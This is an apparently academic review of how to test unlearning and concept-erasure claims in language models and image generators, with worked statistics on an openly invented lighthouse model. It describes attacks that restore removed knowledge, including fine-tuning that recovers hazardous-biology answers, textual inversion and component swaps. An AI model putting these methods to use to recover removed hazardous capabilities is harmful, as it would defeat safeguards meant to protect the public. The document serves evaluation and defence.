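Che and colleagues measured relearning across eight unlearning methods for hazardous biology. A single update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of them. That update used 64 texts of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 33,000 tokens in all. The texts came from a collection of harmless biology, so they can't have taught the model the hazardous facts.

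Part of the rise may not come from recovered facts, though. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, about 20 points more than guessing. An unlearned model could therefore gain that much by relearning shortcuts like this one. The larger recoveries are harder to explain this way, since the best attack recovered more than 30 points against every method that kept the model useful. Against Tamper Attack Resistance, the method with the fluency problems, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks recovered more than 10 points.

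Che and colleagues also checked how well the success of one attack predicts the success of another, using 65 models and 11 attacks. The success of the five text-prompt attacks was strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97). The embedding attack, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to succeed on the same models as the text-prompt attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success. The largest separated deliberate fine-tuning from the other attacks, so passing an embedding test is weaker evidence of resistance to deliberate fine-tuning than of resistance to prompts.

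Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what text prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text-prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a private attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Correlations with the private attack were weaker, and only the correlations for pruning and unrelated fine-tuning remained clear. All 65 models descend from Llama 3 8B and most are successive checkpoints of the same runs, so the results amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

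This makes fine-tuning a useful stress test for a hosted model, even if customers can't fine-tune it. A developer who finds that the model resists fine-tuning has good reason to expect it to resist prompts. If the model fails the test, the developer still doesn't know whether any prompt would work.

### Perfect answers from the wrong weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has actually unlearned it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. Then they trained the first model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Anyone comparing only the models' ordinary answers would have concluded that the first model no longer knew Korean.

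They then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The first model relearned it much faster than the reference model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, relearned it about as slowly as the reference. They got the same pattern when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. So the first model's weights still contained something useful for Korean that didn't appear in its outputs. TOFU's Forget Quality measure can't detect this.

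The remedy is to unlearn first, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. This second step is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. The fresh model learns only what appears in the unlearned model's outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, and every distilled model resisted relearning better than the model it came from. Some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

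Distillation still depends on good unlearning beforehand. On arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible left 80% and 1.3%. Distillation helped less after RMU than after the other method.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the imitation from

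$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. A larger $\alpha$ wipes out more of what the weights retained, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

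If the same proportion held for Stable Diffusion, that would mean 90,000 to 120,000 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with minutes for ESD or UCE. Nobody knows whether it would, because these experiments used language models. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that those models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

### Never learning it in the first place

*Deep Ignorance* tests the same idea at a larger scale by removing the knowledge before training. Its filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a classifier to keep the harmless documents among those flagged in the last phase of training. The models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

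They then fine-tuned the models for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. This took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs and used over 9,000 times as much text as Che and colleagues' single update. The filtered models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly disabled the circuit breakers used for comparison.

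Unlike circuit breakers, filtering can't stop a model from using a passage supplied in the prompt. The two defences work well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the passage. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. The researchers tried to strengthen it by training on false documents about the subject, but this often increased the models' scores.

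They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since making the benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000.

An adversary can easily get training images for most erased image concepts. Pictures of French horns and Van Gogh's paintings are free, and DreamBooth needs only a handful. With these, an adversary could fine-tune even a generator that was never trained on French horns to produce one in minutes.

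### What a developer can claim for an open release

There is no settled standard for such claims. *Deep Ignorance* says that a robust science of managing the risks of open-weight models doesn't yet exist. Practice has lagged too. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly didn't include attacks on the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) collects these attacks and defences against them for language models in one framework and measures safety and general ability after tampering, which should at least make claims easier to compare.

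A developer can't recall an open model once people have copies, so a claim about it has to hold up against attacks that nobody has tried yet. "Cannot generate" is too strong for any of the edited models described here. A defensible claim would specify limits on the attack, for instance that after a given number of fine-tuning steps on a given amount of data, the model had relearned the concept no faster than a reference model. For an image generator, even that would mean only that starting from the released model makes it no easier to build one that draws French horns.

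## Testing a removal claim component by component

An evaluator can test a removal claim only if it states what the model has lost and what an adversary may do to get it back. The experiments described so far suggest this procedure:

1. State the claim and the adversary's access.
2. List the model's components and find out which ones the developer edited.
3. List every route into the model and choose a strong test for each.
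4. Run each test on the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model.
5. Exchange the edited components for the originals and test every combination.

Suppose a developer releases an image generator with one text encoder and one denoiser, both edited, and announces that the model can no longer draw lighthouses. This example is invented, as are all the figures for lighthouses and windmills below.

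### Stating the claim

The announcement could mean that customers who type prompts will rarely see a lighthouse, or that nobody with the weights can get one. It also doesn't specify what counts as a lighthouse. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), even the better erasure methods let through about a quarter of the variants of an erased concept. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five kinds of concept, found that erased concepts often came back when a prompt described them without naming them.

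*Position* recommends tying every unlearning claim to an explicit reference model. For the lighthouse model, the reference would be a model that never learned lighthouses. A testable claim would be that, with the weights fixed, no attack through words, embeddings, latents or images produces lighthouses more often than the same attack does on the reference model. Resistance to fine-tuning would be a separate claim with its own tests.

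### Choosing a test for each route

If the base model is public, comparing the two sets of weights shows which components the developer edited. The evaluator then needs to test every route to the removed content, including those that bypass the edited components. Each test can also supply part of that content itself.

| Route | Test | What the input may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A search that rewrites prompts after checking the pictures | A description of the object |
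| Token embeddings | Textual inversion | Visual detail from the example photographs |
| Encoder output | Optimising the whole array that the denoiser receives | The same, with 77 times as many numbers to hold it |
| Starting latent | Inverting a photograph, then regenerating it with an empty prompt | Most of the photograph |
| Image input | A reference picture fed in through an adapter | The picture's main features |

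The evaluator has to adapt the search to each model under test. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that testing with fixed sets of prompts can overestimate robustness. For the same reason, the evaluator should run textual inversion from scratch on each model instead of reusing an embedding learned on another.

The evaluator should also settle the details of each attack before the final test. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) leave the edited model's weights and prompts unchanged but add a fixed direction, taken from the original model, to the denoiser's activations. As a control, they add a random direction instead. In exploratory tests on a UCE model with cats erased, the better of two settings brought cats back in 76% of pictures. When they fixed the attack in advance and generated new pictures, a detector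 found cats in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for the random direction. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the effect is far smaller than the exploratory tests suggested.

### Comparing the three models

Suppose the evaluator generates 150 pictures per model for each test, as many as Weng and colleagues used per object. Write $o$, $u$ and $r$ for the recovery rates on the original, unlearned and reference models. The share of the gap that remains after unlearning is

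$$\frac{u-r}{o-r}.$$

It is 0% if the attack works no better on the unlearned model than on the reference model, and 100% if unlearning made no difference to the attack.

| Test | Original | Unlearned | Reference | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 85% | 60% | 20% | 40/65 = 62% |
| Inverted latents | 95% | 93% | 90% | 3/5 = 60% |

The two shares are almost equal, but only the one for textual inversion means much. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures has a standard error of

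$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 4.0 percentage points for a rate of 60% and 150 pictures. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With textual inversion, the unlearned model is 40 points above the reference model, with a standard error of 5.2, so the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 50 points. The interval for the share itself is about 48% to 75%.

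With inverted latents, the unlearned model is only 3 points above the reference model, with an interval from about −3 to 9. The original model is 5 points above the reference model, with a standard error of 3.0, so that gap could also be zero. The share, which is the first gap divided by the second, therefore depends mostly on chance. It would have been 14% if four more of the reference model's 150 pictures had contained a lighthouse, and 74% if four fewer had. The same changes would have moved the share for textual inversion only between 60% and 63%.

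The evaluator would need about 7,900 pictures per model to make the second share as precise as the first. Even then, the second share would reveal little, because an attack that produces lighthouses in 90% of attempts on a model that never learned them mostly measures what the photographs supply. The evaluator would do better to find a latent test with a lower reference rate, for example by replacing part of the inverted latent with fresh noise.

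The 62% is the share of this attack's advantage that survived, and a different attack could give a different share. The interval also does not include variation between reference models. If retraining with other random seeds gave reference rates of 10% and 30%, the shares would be 67% and 55%.

### When an attack recovers nothing

At zero recoveries, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the evaluator were certain. In a position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using ordinary error bars for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 data points, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which still have a sensible width at zero recoveries.

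There is also an exact bound. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no recoveries in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

which is 2.0% for 150 trials. The two-sided version in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 2.4%. So zero lighthouses in 150 pictures supports the statement that this attack, with these settings, succeeds at most about 2% of the time. It says nothing about a stronger attack. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes, medical statisticians were already warning in 1983 that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

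The trials also have to be independent, and pictures made with the same learned embedding are not. Suppose the evaluator ran textual inversion five times and generated 30 pictures with each embedding. If an embedding tends to work on nearly all of its pictures or none, the test amounts to five trials, and the upper bound is 45% instead of 2%. It would be better to run textual inversion more times and generate fewer pictures with each embedding.

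Some benchmarks already use far more generated pictures. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a protocol with 10,000 prompts for each erased concept, which would cut the standard error at 60% to half a percentage point. But those prompts are varied descriptions of the concept, and an equally large test of learned embeddings would take much more computation.

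### Detector errors and damaged models

Suppose the detector finds a share $s$ of real lighthouses and wrongly reports one in a share $f$ of other pictures. If the true rate is $p$, the detector reports

$$m=f+(s-f)\,p.$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same for all three models, they cancel out of the share of the gap, but they still affect each individual rate. For example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 2% would report about three lighthouses in 150 pictures from a model that drew none.

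Detector errors may also differ between models, because an edited model can produce fragments that an intact one rarely would. Some of Shi and colleagues' pictures had cat fur but no cat, and their detectors could count these as cats. So they asked three people to judge whether each picture in a sample showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene. Ten of 20 pictures made with the direction from the original model passed, compared with one of 20 made with the random direction.

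The choice of detector can reverse the result. When Rusanovsky and colleagues regenerated their shuffled church picture and put its patches back in order, a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%. An evaluator should therefore check a sample from each model by eye, without knowing which model generated each picture.

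To measure general damage to the model, the evaluator can run the same attacks for something the developer didn't erase, such as a windmill. Suppose textual inversion produces windmills in 84% of pictures from the original model and 82% from the unlearned one. The attack then still works on the unlearned model, and the drop from 85% to 60% for lighthouses is specific to lighthouses. If the windmill rate instead fell to 40%, general damage could explain the whole drop for lighthouses.

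Damage can also be limited to concepts similar to the erased one. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) divides the edited model's accuracy by the base model's, separately for these concepts and for unrelated controls. If both ratios are well below 1 and about equal, the edit has damaged the whole model. A low ratio for similar concepts alone would mean, for example, that removing lighthouses had also made the model less accurate on some other towers.

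### When nobody can train a reference model

Retraining a large image generator without lighthouses costs too much for almost any evaluator. *TILDE* (2026), which introduces an erasure method, calls building a reference model the main practical challenge of this kind of evaluation. As a cheaper substitute, it fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in many styles, then repeats the fine-tuning without the target style.

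Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used the same kind of reference model and trained several with different random seeds. They measured how differently two models respond to the same prompt with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right],$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the reference and unlearned models give to a picture $x$. They estimated the differences in log-probability from the denoisers' errors. For prompts asking for Van Gogh's style, two reference models differed by 1.9. The model before unlearning differed from a reference model by 108, and after ESD the difference was 209, although a style classifier gave ESD a perfect score. The ESD model drew pictures with no particular style, while the reference models consistently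 drew in a wrong one.

This shows that ESD doesn't behave like a model that lacks the style, but it doesn't show that the style is still there. The reference models have a weakness too. They were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on Van Gogh's paintings, so leaving his style out of the fine-tuning data doesn't produce a model that never learned it. The "wrong" style in these pictures was full of blues, browns and wavy patterns, which the model may have partly learned from the real paintings.

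*Position* accepts other substitutes, such as a small-scale retraining study or the last checkpoint before the data entered training, if the developer states what the substitute fails to capture. Photographs of objects too new to be in the training data give a rough lower bound for textual inversion and inverted latents.

Without a substitute, the evaluator can still give a range for the share of the gap. The share falls as the reference rate rises, so it is largest when the reference rate is zero. For textual inversion on the lighthouse model, the range is 0% to 71% (60/85). That is too wide to decide whether the model kept anything, but the 60% recovery rate still shows what an adversary can get.

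Published results have the same problem. In the inpainting test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the classifier's recognition rate for the erased objects fell only from 77.7% to between 61.7% and 69.1% after erasure. A model that had never learned the objects might also have scored above 60%, but nobody has measured this.

### Exchanging the components

Recovery rates for the whole model don't show which component holds the erasure. To find out, the evaluator can combine the original and edited encoders with the original and edited denoisers and give all four combinations the same ordinary prompts and starting noise. For the invented model, the results might look like this:

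| | Original denoiser | Edited denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Original text encoder | 92% | 70% |
| Edited text encoder | 6% | 3% |

The released model draws lighthouses in 3% of pictures, but restoring the original encoder raises the rate to 70%. The encoder edit therefore caused most of the reduction, and the edited denoiser can still draw lighthouses when it receives the original encoder's embedding. The next table lists the possible patterns when the released combination has a low rate.

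| Original encoder with edited denoiser | Edited encoder with original denoiser | What this locates |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The erasure is in the encoder, and restoring the original encoder undoes it |
| Low | High | The erasure is in the denoiser, though other embeddings may still get past it |
| Low | Low | Each edit suppresses the concept without the other |
| High | High | Only the two edits together suppress the concept |

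If the developer trained the two components together, a fifth pattern is possible, in which both mixed combinations fail to draw lighthouses but the released one still draws them. In that case the encoder has a new embedding for "lighthouse" that only the edited denoiser can use, so the developer has relabelled the concept rather than removed it.

A mixed pair can also fail because its components no longer fit together, so the evaluator should also test all four combinations with prompts for windmills. If a pair rarely produces windmills either, its low rate for lighthouses doesn't show where the erasure is. Since the exchange uses ordinary prompts, the evaluator still needs to run the embedding and latent tests even if the edited denoiser has a low rate with the original encoder.

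If the developer edited only one component, there are only two models to compare. Fuchi and Takagi made this comparison when they moved an encoder with Snoopy erased into Stable Diffusion 1.4. They conclude that "we can be sure that the concept is also erased" from any model using that encoder. This is reasonable for prompts that go through the edited encoder, but wrong as a statement about the weights, because the denoiser was unchanged.

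Lee and colleagues have tried several such exchanges, moving their edited encoder into Flux and into customised diffusion models. They also combined it with edited denoisers and report that the two kinds of edit reinforce each other. An evaluator should still report the mixed combinations separately, because a low rate with both edits doesn't show how much either would do alone.

The number of combinations doubles with each edited component. A generator with three text encoders and a denoiser has 16 combinations if the developer edited all four. For a vision-language model, the evaluator can swap the image encoder, the projector and the language model in the same way, testing with both typed questions and photographs.

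### What existing evaluations cover

No published evaluation seems to follow the whole procedure, but the closest work on image generators covers different parts of it. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a software library that runs 12 erasure methods through nine measurements. Three of these are attacks, all of which search over prompts. Its public leaderboard covers only nudity, and its stated plans include more concepts and newer models but no other routes of attack.

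| Evaluation | Routes attacked | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Mansi and colleagues | Words | No |
| Weng and colleagues | Words, token embeddings, starting latents | No |
| *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* | Words, token embeddings, unfinished and masked pictures | No |
| Shi and colleagues | The denoiser's activations | No, but a random control |
| Cho and colleagues | None | Yes, by fine-tuning |

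The evaluations with the strongest attacks have no reference model, and the one with reference models uses only ordinary prompts. None of them compares the four combinations of encoder and denoiser. Weng and colleagues tested the original model with words but not with learned embeddings, so we can't tell how close their learned embeddings came to the highest possible rate.

Tests in papers on new methods are improving somewhat. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports textual inversion alongside two prompt attacks, paraphrases and neighbouring concepts. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) gives the unlearned model latents that already contain information about the concept, made from 50 pictures by the original model. It counts the unlearning as genuine only if a classifier's confidence in the concept is close to zero. That standard may be too strict, since a model that never learned the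 concept might also complete some of those pictures.

Language-model benchmarks also differ in whether they include a retrained reference model. According to *Position*, TOFU and MUSE include one, while RWKU (real-world knowledge) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge) do not. Several later papers use TOFU but leave out the reference model, so they measure only whether the unlearned model stops giving the expected answer.

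### The strongest statement each result allows

| Result | Strongest statement |
|---|---|
| No lighthouses in 150 pictures from independent ordinary prompts | Prompts like these produce a lighthouse at most about 2% of the time |
| An attack succeeds, and there is no reference model | An adversary with this access can get lighthouses from the model |
| An attack succeeds about equally often on the unlearned and reference models | This attack gives no evidence that the model kept anything |
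| An attack succeeds clearly more often on the unlearned model than on the reference model | The developer did not remove lighthouses from the model |
| Restoring the original encoder brings lighthouses back | The edited denoiser can still draw lighthouses from ordinary embeddings |
| Attacks on every route do no better than on the reference model, and still work for windmills | Against these attacks, and within sampling error, the model behaves as if it had never learned lighthouses |

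For the hypothetical model, the evaluator can report that textual inversion produces lighthouses 30 to 50 percentage points more often than on a model that never learned them. The developer could still say that ordinary prompts rarely produce a lighthouse as long as the original text encoder isn't restored.
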